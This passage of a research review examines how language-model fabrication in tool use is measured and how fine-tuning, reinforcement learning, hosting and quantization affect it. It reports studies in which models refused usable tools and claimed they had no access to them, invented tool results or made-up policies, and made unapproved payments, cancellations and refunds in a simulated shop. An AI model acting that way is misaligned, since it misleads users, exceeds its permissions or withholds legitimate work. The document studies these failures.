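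An overall accuracy score for a judge doesn't reveal which way it errs. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes two judges with matching scores on one type of hallucination. The judge called pplx missed 31.5% of hallucinations and raised false alarms on 3.2% of sound answers, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%. If *t* is the true rate, *m* the share of hallucinations missed and *f* the share of false alarms, then:

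measured rate = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*

If the true rate were 10%, the measured rate would be 9.7% with pplx and 35.3% with gpt-6-sol. False alarms distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low, because most answers are then sound.

The measured rate depends as much on the definition of a hallucination as on the judge. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checked both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. On research questions without web search, GPT-5.2-thinking failed the source check 28.1% of the time and the content check 73.8% of the time. A test like Naser's, which checked only whether references existed, would have missed the more common content failures.

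In the same study, web search reversed the order of two models. GPT-5.2-thinking failed the content check less often than Claude Opus 4.5 without search (73.8% against 83.9%), but more often with it (51.6% against 29.5%). Each model used its developer's own search tool, so the comparison with search is partly a comparison of the tools.

Scorers can also mistake requests for clarification for wrong answers. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models questions with a key detail removed, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored, but both had marked replies incorrect for only asking which chief the user meant. An audit moved 247 refusals and requests for clarification into a separate category. On the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or refused 33.7% of the time and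 answered wrongly 34.5% of the time, so counting the requests and refusals as errors would nearly double the error rate.

Some scoring choices make little difference. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which tested whether models could say who wrote academic papers, tried three formulas that treat invented and missing names differently. The resulting rates correlated above 0.98, and the ranking of academic fields stayed the same. Changing how the rate is calculated from the same labels therefore appears safer than changing how the labels are made.

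### When a tool fails

A test's prompts can make fabrication easy or hard, and the mix of prompts sets the rate. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that never returned anything usable. A request for a bank balance might produce an error message, an empty result or a garbled string such as "#Zx!!". The honest response is to report that the lookup failed.

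Sethi and colleagues call a response dishonest if it states a value without warning or declines for a made-up reason, such as a policy that doesn't exist. This measure is a little broader than invention because it also counts repeating "#Zx!!" as the balance. The model gave dishonest responses 14.10% of the time under a prompt that was written to resemble a real deployment and told it to base its answer on the tool's value, and 10.17% of the time without that instruction.

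The type of failure affected the rate much more than the prompt did. Under the deployment prompt, the model was dishonest 0% of the time when the tool reported an error, and 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". The benchmark had eight equally common failure types, two of which carried an error signal. The overall rate would have been 18.8% with only the six types that had no error signal, and 9.4% if half of the failures had carried one. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often each type of failure occurs in practice, so none of these mixes can be treated as the true one.

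Adding an instruction to declare whether the lookup had succeeded cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. Developers often build agents with frameworks that supply a ready-made prompt, and under the prompt from CrewAI, one such framework, the rate was 24.67%. That isn't directly comparable with 14.10%, because the CrewAI test used different items and replayed a single turn instead of running a live tool loop. A closer comparison is LlamaIndex, another framework tested by replay, where the rate was 13.41%.

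Sethi and colleagues repeated part of the test on three more models. Moving from the neutral prompt to the deployment prompt raised the fabrication rate by 17.49 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.33 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.24 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 5.52 for the original model. The rate rose in all four models, but the largest rise was about three times the smallest. The four models come from only two developers, Google and OpenAI, so this is a modest test of whether the effect generalizes.

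### When nobody needs the tool

Merely offering a tool can change how a model answers from memory. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, an overlapping team, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), asked six models 500 easy questions with and without a related tool that couldn't help. One example is asking which planet is closest to the Sun while offering a tool that looks up astronomical data. With the tool, the overall share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%, but the models differed greatly.

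| Model | Correct with no tool (%) | Correct with an unneeded tool (%) | Called the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

Unnecessary tool calls can't explain the whole drop, since Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It correctly named an anemometer when it had no tool, but when a weather tool was available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama called the tool most of the time, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its drop.

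These are lost answers rather than fabrications, but they affect how to read a fabrication rate. A model that gives fewer answers has fewer chances to fabricate, so adding a tool could lower its rate without making it more reliable. The size of that effect would also depend on the model.

When the conversation already included a tool call, Llama's share of correct answers recovered from 38.0% to 65.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.6% to 63.2%.

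### The same weights on different servers

Like Hung, many researchers use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can run the same weights differently. Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K2 model and then compared other companies' versions with its own. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent 4,000 requests to each service.

In November 2025, Moonshot's own service made 1,274 tool calls with the September version of K2, and all of them had the required format. On other hosts, the share was 84% of 644 calls at Nebius and 72% of 1,266 calls at Together, though several hosts reached 100%. Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly to measure random variation, and the Nebius result fell far outside that range. Moonshot sells access to K2 itself and treats its own service as the standard, so these results are better evidence that hosts differ than that Moonshot's service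 is the best.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such gap to its causes. vLLM is free software for running language models, and an engineer using it with K2's weights got 218 valid tool calls where Moonshot's service had produced 1,286. The main culprit was the chat template. vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn, so the model often carried on with plain text when it should have called a tool. Repairs to the template raised the count to 1,007.

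Another 318 calls still failed validation. Some of them named tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service had no such failures because it used constrained decoding to block the names of undeclared tools. A researcher who tested K2 only through Moonshot would therefore have missed the calls to undeclared tools that the downloaded weights produce.

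Hosts can differ even when their software isn't faulty. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to incorrect generation settings, such as temperature. An outsider may be unable to identify the cause of a difference. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy and warns that a mismatch could mean heavy compression or just a different chat template. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing models, notes that some hosts may serve compressed versions without saying so.

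On ordinary benchmarks the differences are usually smaller than in the K2 case. *Token Arena* (2026) found a range of 4.8 points on a general quality score across 19 services running gpt-oss-120B. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) compared different serving software for the same models. The software alone produced a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, which rose to about 4.4 with random sampling and each program's default settings.

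There are exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that this model scored ten points lower on a set of math problems when it ran on the program Ollama, but that the order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons. So a host or server program is more likely to distort a model's exact score than to reverse a large gap between two models. These are accuracy scores, though, and fabrication rates may be more or less sensitive to the set-up.

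### Compressed weights

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. Many researchers use it to fit a model onto one graphics card. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects customer-service agents from the Gemma and Qwen families. In the telecom tasks, the agent and a simulated customer had separate tools, and the agent sometimes tried to use the customer's.

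At 16 bits, 19.5% of Gemma-4-31B's tool calls named a tool outside its list, compared with 38.3% at 4 bits. Qwen-3.6-27B's rate rose only from 0.38% to 0.47%. Nearly all of Gemma's wrong names belonged to real tools on the customer's side, such as one for switching on airplane mode, so most of these errors were mix-ups between the customer's tools and the model's own, rather than invented tools. In the retail tasks, where the customer had no tools, neither model made this kind of error.

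Compression mostly made Gemma repeat its existing mistakes more often. Only three of its 1,646 wrong calls at 4 bits used a name that it had never used at 16 bits. Jang and colleagues suggest that compression adds small random errors to the model's calculations, which change decisions that were already close. That would explain why compression hardly affected Qwen, which seldom made the mistake at 16 bits. But a smaller Gemma model started from almost the same rate as the larger one, 19.3%, and rose only to 23.1%, a change that could be due to chance. A high rate at 16 bits therefore suggests a risk that compression will raise it, but doesn't reliably predict that it will.

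Gemma's score for completed tasks hardly changed, from 66.7% before compression to 65.4% after. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, which gave the model chances to recover. With a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the versions would have been 16.7 points. A researcher who checked only the final score would have concluded that the compressed model was a fair substitute for the original.

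Compression also makes models invent more software packages. In *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), compressing the weights of a model with half a billion parameters to 4 bits raised its package hallucination rate from 53.58% to 98.78% on one set of programming tasks. The increase at 8 bits was moderate. This casts further doubt on the size comparison by Dasu and colleagues, who compressed only their smaller models. No standard correction can separate the effects of size and compression afterward, because the same compression doubled the error rate of one Gemma model and barely changed that of a Qwen model.

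## What does fine-tuning for function calling teach a model to do when no offered tool fits?

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) describe a model that called unsuitable tools after they had trained it for function calling. When asked for the external rate of return on an investment, it called the only tool available, which calculates the internal rate. It should have replied that it had no suitable tool. When asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait, it passed "Lion" as the variant's identifier to a tool that looks up genetic variants. That call had the right format, but its argument was in effect fabricated.

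### What the model learns from each example

Developers usually teach function calling through supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model (the starting model) further on examples of good replies. Some also use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results.

A training example is a recorded conversation. It begins with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and parameters, followed by the user's request and the reply the model should learn to give. Longer examples continue with the tool's output and a final answer. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen et al., 2024) illustrates the format with the request "What is 1 + 2?" The right reply is add(a=1, b=2) if the list contains an addition tool, but an empty list if the only tool multiplies.

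The model processes the whole conversation, but the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, usually covers only the assistant's turns:

loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log(probability of each token, given everything before it)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the assistant's turns, so training raises the probability of the example replies. The tool list matters only as far as it helps predict those replies.

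The first token of a reply often determines whether the model calls a tool or answers in words. For a group of training examples that the model can't distinguish, let *c* be the share that start with a call. If the model starts a call with probability *x*, its average loss on that token is −*c* log *x* − (1 − *c*) log(1 − *x*), which is lowest when *x* = *c*. If every training example starts with a call, *c* = 1 for every group, and the model can minimize this part of the loss by always calling. It still has to use the tool descriptions to get the names and arguments right, so its calls can improve while its decision to call stops depending on whether any tool fits.

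### How benchmarks score a decline

Most of the evidence comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark. Its irrelevance detection score is how often a model makes no call when none of the offered tools fits the prompt. BFCL's developers wrote 240 of the prompts for this test, and users contributed another 884, which BFCL calls "live". *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 80.2% for leading models and 62.5% for open-source ones.

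BFCL's irrelevance detection score isn't a fabrication rate, because it counts any reply without a readable call as a correct decline, even if the model makes up an answer in plain prose. When Kovalenko and Redchych tested Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, BFCL's software couldn't find a call in any of the model's replies, so the model scored 100% for irrelevance detection and 0% on every task that required a call. With a more lenient parser, its irrelevance detection score was 87.5%.

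Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran the same model on 750 BFCL prompts that require a call and scored 80% of its replies as correct. The other team had scored it at 0% on the same kinds of BFCL prompts. The two teams probably asked for calls in different formats, which may explain the gap.

### How many examples without a fitting tool?

While training small models on a public set of 60,000 function-calling examples in 2024, Lin and colleagues noticed that as the models got better at calling functions, they got worse at recognizing that no function fit. The team therefore took 7,500 examples from the same set, removed the correct function from each list of offered functions and changed the target reply to an empty list.

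They chose that number after training Qwen2-1.5B on 10,000 examples with different shares of the new kind. A larger share improved irrelevance detection but weakened function calling, and a share of about 10% gave the best overall result. They warn that the best share may differ for other models and data.

The finished Hammer-7B model scored 72.87% on irrelevance detection, below the 79.76% scored by xLAM-7B-fc, which Lin and colleagues describe as trained on the original 60,000 examples. Hammer-7B started from a Qwen model and xLAM-7B-fc from a DeepSeek one. The gap therefore suggests that differences between starting models can outweigh the effect of the extra examples, but it doesn't show that those examples failed.

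A 10% share worked less well for OculusMindAI, a developer that fine-tuned Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. Accuracy on the user-contributed calling tasks rose from 66.25% to 79.13%, but irrelevance detection fell from 89.58% to 82.50% on the benchmark authors' prompts and from 85.29% to 69.12% on the users' prompts. The developer had set the share without first measuring how well the starting model declined, and that model turned out to be good at declining already. These figures come from a single training run.

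In *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B*, Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI to turn requests in Tajik into tool calls. They kept only conversations with at least one call. In Glaive, a public dataset and their largest source, this removed 15,144 of the 78,362 conversations that offered tools.

The accuracy of the model's calls in English barely changed (76.55% before and 77.24% after), but its irrelevance detection fell from 62.1% to 31.0%. The test had only 29 such prompts, of which the model correctly declined 18 before and nine after. The reported p-value of 0.035 corresponds to 12 prompts that changed from right to wrong and three that changed from wrong to right. This is reasonable evidence of a decline, but the sample is too small to measure its size precisely.

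In Tajik, the score fell from 31.0% to 6.9%, or from nine correct declines to two. A stricter parser had put the starting model at 89.7%, because it missed calls that the model wrote in other formats. Saidzoda and colleagues think their filter probably caused the drop, but they haven't retrained the model with the discarded conversations. They also trained the model on plain Tajik text before the function-calling stage, which may have contributed.

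### One starting model, several sets of data

Kovalenko and Redchych isolate the effect of the data better because they trained the same starting model, Qwen3-4B, on several versions of one dataset. Each version had about 21,000 examples. Around 6,000 came from a simulated office assistant they built, with tools for email, calendars and tasks, and the rest came from public datasets.

The first three columns of figures are BFCL scores in percent. The last is the number of times the model paid for, cancelled or refunded something without the customer's approval in 547 tasks in a simulated online shop that was not part of the training.

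| Training data | Correct calls | Correct declines | Correct declines, user prompts | Unapproved shop actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 81.1 | 7 |
| Unfiltered | 31.4 | 95.8 | 87.6 | 37 |
| Refusal templates removed | 84.8 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 24 |
| Filtered, plus missing-tool declines | 87.0 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 42 |
| Filtered, plus near-miss declines | 86.7 | 89.6 | 77.6 | 64 |

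The unfiltered data taught the model to refuse. About 780 conversations from one public source contained stock phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that can do this". After training, the model made no call on 374 of 400 simple Python tasks, all of which the starting model had answered with a call. In 255 of those replies, it said it had no access to the tool it had just been given. Its high score for declining therefore doesn't show that it learned to recognize when no tool fits. The model solved 99.4% of the team's own office tasks, so those tasks did not reveal the problem.

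Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 public conversations with refusal templates and limited the number of other examples that opened without a call. This restored most of the calling accuracy, but irrelevance detection fell to 75.0%, below the starting model's 88.8%. Every public conversation left in the data contained a call, so the filter had removed the useful declines along with the bad refusals.

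Kovalenko and Redchych tried two ways to get the model to decline again. One removed the necessary tool from 299 of the office tasks and made a short decline the target reply. This resembles the Hammer method, though with far fewer examples. The main irrelevance score stayed at exactly 75.0%, and the score on user-contributed prompts fell. They argue that the model had learned to decline when the right kind of tool was absent, whereas BFCL prompts always include a tool with a plausible name.

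The other method supplied such near misses directly. The team took public requests and replaced their tools with one to three others on a similar topic. They gave 6,000 of these requests to the starting model before fine-tuning. It declined 3,831, and the team used 1,500 of those declines as target replies. Irrelevance detection rose to 89.6%, about level with the starting model.

Because the targets were the starting model's own replies, this recipe may mainly preserve a skill that the model already had. It might do less for a model that seldom declines, and the team tried it only on Qwen3-4B. As a side effect, the number of unapproved payments, cancellations and refunds in the shop rose from 24 to 64.

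A small amount of data can also have the opposite effect, making a model much less likely to recognize that no offered tool fits. In another experiment, the team continued training the filtered model on 996 pairs, each contrasting a correct call with a stock refusal, and penalized the refusals. After 300 training steps, irrelevance detection was 36.2%, compared with 77.5% for a control model trained for the same number of extra steps without the pairs.

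### The same recipe on other models

Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the filtered recipe on a smaller Qwen3 and on two models from other families, Phi-4-mini and Falcon3-3B. The table gives the models' BFCL scores in percent before and after training.

| Starting model | Correct calls, before | Correct calls, after | Correct declines, before | Correct declines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 75.0 |
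| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 35.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 24.7 | 74.5 | 87.5 | 73.8 |
| Falcon3-3B | 53.2 | 79.7 | 34.6 | 34.2 |

Phi-4-mini's "before" scores use the lenient parser. Under the official parser, its calling accuracy would appear to rise from 0% to 74.5%, but about a third of that gain would come only from a change of format.

None of the four models got better at declining when no tool fit, but the drop in how often they declined ranged from almost nothing to 46 percentage points. The drops for the two Qwen models differed by 32 points, so even a result from the same family would have been a poor predictor. Falcon3-3B barely changed, probably because it already called an unsuitable tool about two times in three before fine-tuning. Testing only that model would have wrongly suggested that this training doesn't affect declining.

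Adding the missing-tool declines also gave mixed results. Irrelevance detection rose to 43.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 78.8% for Phi-4-mini, but largely because both models called tools less often overall. Falcon3-3B almost stopped using tools in the shop. Its average there fell from 6.20 calls per task to 0.01, and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

All four models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the team trained each of these versions once. They trained small add-ons to the weights (LoRA adapters) rather than the full models, which may limit what a model learns and forgets.

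### When the wrong tool looks right

A benchmark can miss this weakness if its unsuitable tools are too easy to rule out. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues built 5,050 cases in which the request supplies a value for every parameter of a tool with the wrong purpose. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games. That tool takes a title and a region, so the model can fill in both fields.

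Two of the five models the researchers tested, ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B, are function-calling versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ToolACE called the wrong tool in 40.67% of cases and Watt-Tool in 10.51%. When the researchers paired requests with random tools instead, the rates were 0.12% and 0%, and no model exceeded 0.16%. Judged only on random tools, both models would have seemed to have solved the problem and to perform about equally well.

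The two models share a starting model, so the fourfold gap between them probably comes mostly from how their developers trained them afterward. The gap doesn't show whether that training made either model better or worse than the original Llama, which Liu and colleagues left out because it didn't follow the call format consistently.

The number of matching parameters also affects the error rate. With four more matching parameters on each tool, the rate rose to about 71% for ToolACE and 40% for Watt-Tool. Three Qwen3 models showed the same trend, and the worst reached 90%.

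Training on examples of declining to call a tool also helped in a study by Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on part of their dataset, and its rate of wrong calls on the test portion fell from 30.39% to 1.41%. That rate counts only calls to unsuitable tools, so a model that never called a tool would score 0%.

### Invented names among Llama's relatives

Function-calling training might also change how often a model invents the name of a tool or parameter when a suitable tool is available. Yeats and colleagues sorted the replies of 18 open-weight models into correct calls and six kinds of error. The table shows their percentages for four 8-billion-parameter models as counts out of 750 replies. An argument has the wrong type if, for instance, it is text where the tool expects a number. The last column comes from a second test, with 35,781 prompts from Glaive.

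| Model | Correct | Wrong argument type | Invented name | Invented name, Glaive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 398 | 278 | 6 | 2.10 |
| Hermes-2-Pro | 632 | 36 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Hermes-3 | 627 | 38 | 16 | 0.91 |
| xLAM-2 | 654 | 34 | 2 | 0.41 |

Type errors affect 37% of the Instruct model's replies and about 5% of those from the three tool-tuned models, a difference far too large to be chance. The difference also appears on Glaive, where the rate is 19.14% for the Instruct model and at most 0.06% for the others.

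The counts of invented names are much less conclusive. Hermes-3's rate of 2.13% looks much worse than the Instruct model's 0.80%, but the counts are only 16 replies and six. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.05 before any correction for comparing several models. xLAM-2 had two such replies, and comparing it with the Instruct model gives a p-value of about 0.29. The clearest difference is between two of the tool-tuned models, Hermes-3 and xLAM-2, with a p-value of about 0.001.

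Each reply gets only one label, so a reply labeled as a type error may also contain an invented name. Among replies not labeled as type errors, the Instruct model invented a name in 6 of 472 (1.3%) and Hermes-3 in 16 of 712 (2.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On Glaive, by contrast, Hermes-3 invented names less than half as often as the Instruct model. With so many prompts, chance can't explain the difference, but familiarity with the data might. The training sources that Saidzoda and colleagues list include a public function-calling dataset from Nous Research, the developer of Hermes-3, and part of that dataset carries Glaive's name. If Hermes-3 trained on similar conversations, the Glaive test would understate how often it invents names with unfamiliar data.

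None of these rows is a clean comparison of one model before and after function-calling training. Nous Research states that it fine-tuned Hermes-3 from Llama 3.1, but not whether it started from the Instruct model or the base model, which only continues text. Yeats and colleagues describe Hermes-3 and the Instruct model as having the same base, which would mean that Hermes-3 wasn't trained from the Instruct model. Hermes-3's training also covered role-play and long conversations. Hermes-2-Pro, going by its full name, derives from the older Llama 3. Yeats and colleagues don't give xLAM-2's starting model.

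A check of names also can't detect invented tool results, which are what Gurram's 42.5% for Hermes-3 counted.

### Errors that are harder to detect

Yeats and colleagues mainly wanted to catch bad calls before software executes them. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate whether the call it has just written is wrong. They measured each probe by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong call a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, which would be 50% for guessing.

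The probes reached 90–95% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 72–83% on Hermes-3. A probe set to catch 90% of the errors also flagged 15–35% of the Instruct model's correct calls and 50–60% of Hermes-3's. Across nine models of about this size, probes averaged about 5 percentage points lower on the four tuned for tools than on the five general ones.

This may not mean function-calling training hides errors. About 79% of the Instruct model's errors were type errors, which may be easier to recognize than a plausible but wrong value. Hermes-3 also made fewer errors, so with 70% of the data used for training, its probes had only about 86 to learn from, compared with about 246 for the Instruct model. On the much larger Glaive dataset, probes scored between 92% and 98% on five models, including Hermes-3 and two others tuned for tools.

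## Does that training change how often a model fabricates when it has no tools?

People also use models tuned for function calling in ordinary chat, with no tools attached. If someone asks for the current temperature in Lisbon, a model trained to call a weather service must either reply that it can't look this up or make up a number.

### Three hypotheses

Leaving aside unclear replies, a model's answers divide into three shares:

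*c* + *f* + *a* = 1

Here *c* is the share of correct answers, *f* the share of fabrications and *a* the share of abstentions. On questions that need live data, *c* is close to zero, so *f* can fall only if *a* rises.

Tool training might lower *f*. A model trained to fetch the weather may learn that it should look temperatures up instead of recalling them. If so, it should abstain more often than its starting model when a question needs a missing tool. Support for this idea is only indirect. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) argues for teaching models to look facts up instead of training the facts into their weights. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for good use of a search tool raised the share of questions it answered correctly without searching. But the search tool was available throughout, so the result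 doesn't show what the model does when it can neither search nor recall the answer.

Training might instead raise *f*. The typical training conversation contains a call, a result and a confident answer, and a model without the tool may still produce all three, inventing the result. If so, invented calls and results should become more common as training goes on, especially for requests that resemble the training tasks.

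*f* might also stay the same, if the training affects the model's behavior only when the prompt lists tools. Without that list, the tuned model would behave like its starting model, and any differences between model families would remain after the training.

### A benchmark of missing tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Reasoning Trap*. They took 349 tools from an existing safety benchmark, covering areas such as transport, finance and healthcare, and had ChatGPT-4o write requests that need them. Reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory. This left 296 tools, each with two requests, one for each test condition.

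In the no-tool condition, the user asks the model to use a particular tool. For example, one user asks it to find a restaurant's address with get_restaurant_address. The model has no tools, and its system prompt contains only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. In the distractor condition, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has one irrelevant tool. For example, one user wants a vehicle to take a different highway, but the only tool updates the vehicle's sensor calibration.

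DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, judges the replies. It marks a reply as a hallucination if the tested model claims to have the missing tool, uses it, makes up a substitute or answers the question anyway. It marks a reply as correct if the model admits that the tool is missing or shows how the user could call the tool if they had it. Yin and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and found that the vast majority agreed with human judgment, but they don't report an agreement rate.

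The no-tool condition is a harder test than the Lisbon question because the user's wording implies that the tool exists. A model can fail by going along with the user's mistake, even if it would have admitted that it didn't know the address when asked in the ordinary way.

The hallucination rate also combines different failures. In one reply, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the restaurant tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. In another, a tool-trained version of the model wrote out a call to transfer $500 between two accounts and said it would transfer the money. The judge marked both as hallucinations, but only the restaurant reply invents a result. Yin and colleagues don't report how many replies of each kind there were, so the share with an invented result could be well below the reported rate.

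### Training with and without written reasoning

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that require several tools. The method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the rewards:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of all attempts at that task

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1, while the other three earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Every SynTool task comes with the tools needed to solve it, so a reply saying that no suitable tool exists always fails. Training makes that reply less likely whenever another attempt at the same task succeeds.

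The team trained one version to call tools directly and another to write out its reasoning first, using the same data, reward and training settings for both. The table gives hallucination rates in percent and the average reward on SynTool validation tasks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tool | Distractor tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (starting model) | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
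| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Direct training is the closest test of what tool training alone does, but its effect without tools is uncertain. With 296 requests per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.6-point rise is about −1 to +14 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Comparing the versions request by request might narrow it. The distractor rate rose by 8.9 points, with an interval of about 1 to 17, which is some evidence that direct training made the model worse at handling missing tools.

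The jump to 90.2% is far too large to come from the choice of requests. Yin and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations are most closely associated with the reasoning step, not with reinforcement learning in general. That is reasonable, but the reward of the version that reasoned first also rose much more during training, by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for direct training. Some of the extra hallucination may therefore come from learning the tool tasks more thoroughly. Comparing the two versions at the same reward level would help separate these explanations.

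A general decline in the ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the jump. The version that reasoned first dropped only slightly on IFEval, a test of following basic instructions (62.4 to 59.8), and on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints (60.8 to 59.4). Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who checked only these three benchmarks would have seen better tool use and nearly unchanged instruction following, but missed the change in how the model responds when tools are missing.

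When the team trained the same starting model on school math problems (GSM8K) instead of tool data, the model also hallucinated more in both conditions as its math improved. This weakens the idea that the model hallucinates only because it has practised calling tools.

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They compared its internal activations before and after training, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. After the math training, the score stayed above 0.9 for math problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. This suggested that the training had disturbed the handling of tools in particular. In the version trained on tools, however, the score fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the early layers for both kinds of input, which doesn't fit the explanation that only the handling of tools changes.

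### What the comparison across families covers

All the reinforcement-learning experiments in *The Reasoning Trap*, including those in the appendices, start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper presents its effect as holding across model families, but that is true only of its comparisons between standard models and versions that reason more.

The table shows the hallucination rates in the no-tool condition, in percent.

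| Model | Standard | Reasoning | Source of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 96.3 | Distillation |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 74.3 | Distillation |
| DeepSeek 671B | 10.8 | 17.6 | Separate release |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.1 | 8.8 | Built-in switch |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1 | 5.4 | Built-in switch |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.7 | 6.1 | Separate release |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4 | 29.4 | Separate release |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | Separate release |

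The reasoning version fabricates more often in all eight pairs, both without tools and in the distractor condition. This is good evidence that the direction of the effect holds for other models, although five of the eight pairs are Qwen models. The size of the effect varies widely. It is 26 percentage points for Qwen3 4B but only about one for Qwen3 8B, a difference of roughly four requests out of 296 that could easily be chance.

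None of these pairs isolates the effect of tool training. The built-in switch turns reasoning on or off in the same weights, so it involves no training. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, here DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek started its Qwen distillation from a math version of Qwen2.5 and its Llama distillation from the base model, so neither pair compares the same model before and after training.

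The standard versions' rates differ by a factor of about 60, from 1.0% for Kimi K2 to 62.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the distractor condition, Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 99.7% before any extra reasoning, so training could hardly raise it further.

A much smaller test ranked two of these models in the opposite order. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a LessWrong forum post, reports how five models answered questions about things like the current weather in Tokyo, with and without tools. Qwen3 32B falsely claimed to have used a tool in 16.7% of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B in none. When asked for Apple's stock price with no tools available, Qwen3 reasoned that it had a get_stock_price tool and reported a price of $193.67.

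Each condition had only 6 to 14 trials, so the 16.7% could be a single reply out of six. Small samples can't easily explain Llama's result, though, because even with zero failures in six trials, the Wilson interval reaches 39%, below the 62.5% that Yin and colleagues measured. The different prompts and scoring probably matter more. The Tokyo question doesn't name a tool, and the scorer searched for phrases that claim a lookup, so it could miss an invented temperature stated without such a phrase.

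### A related test with failing tools

No one appears to have repeated the tool training from *The Reasoning Trap* on a model from another family. The closest independent study, by Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), also uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on 6,050 examples of looking up places in Beijing, replacing the real names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

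In one test by Lv and colleagues, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. The starting model refused to answer 12.2% of the time, but after supervised fine-tuning that fell to at most 0.3%. In the cases they examined, the fine-tuned model gave an unsupported answer as if the tool had worked. A version trained by reinforcement learning often noted the error and then made up an answer. Its training reward was weighted 80% for accuracy and 20% for format, so on the solvable training tasks a refusal could never score higher than a well-formatted wrong answer.

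These results suggest that tool training raises fabrication, at least with this kind of data. When Lv and colleagues added altered examples, including some that ended in a refusal, the refusal rate rose to at least 97.8%. But the model still had a list of tools in its prompt, so the test can't show whether tool training also raises fabrication in plain chat.

### Evidence from accuracy scores

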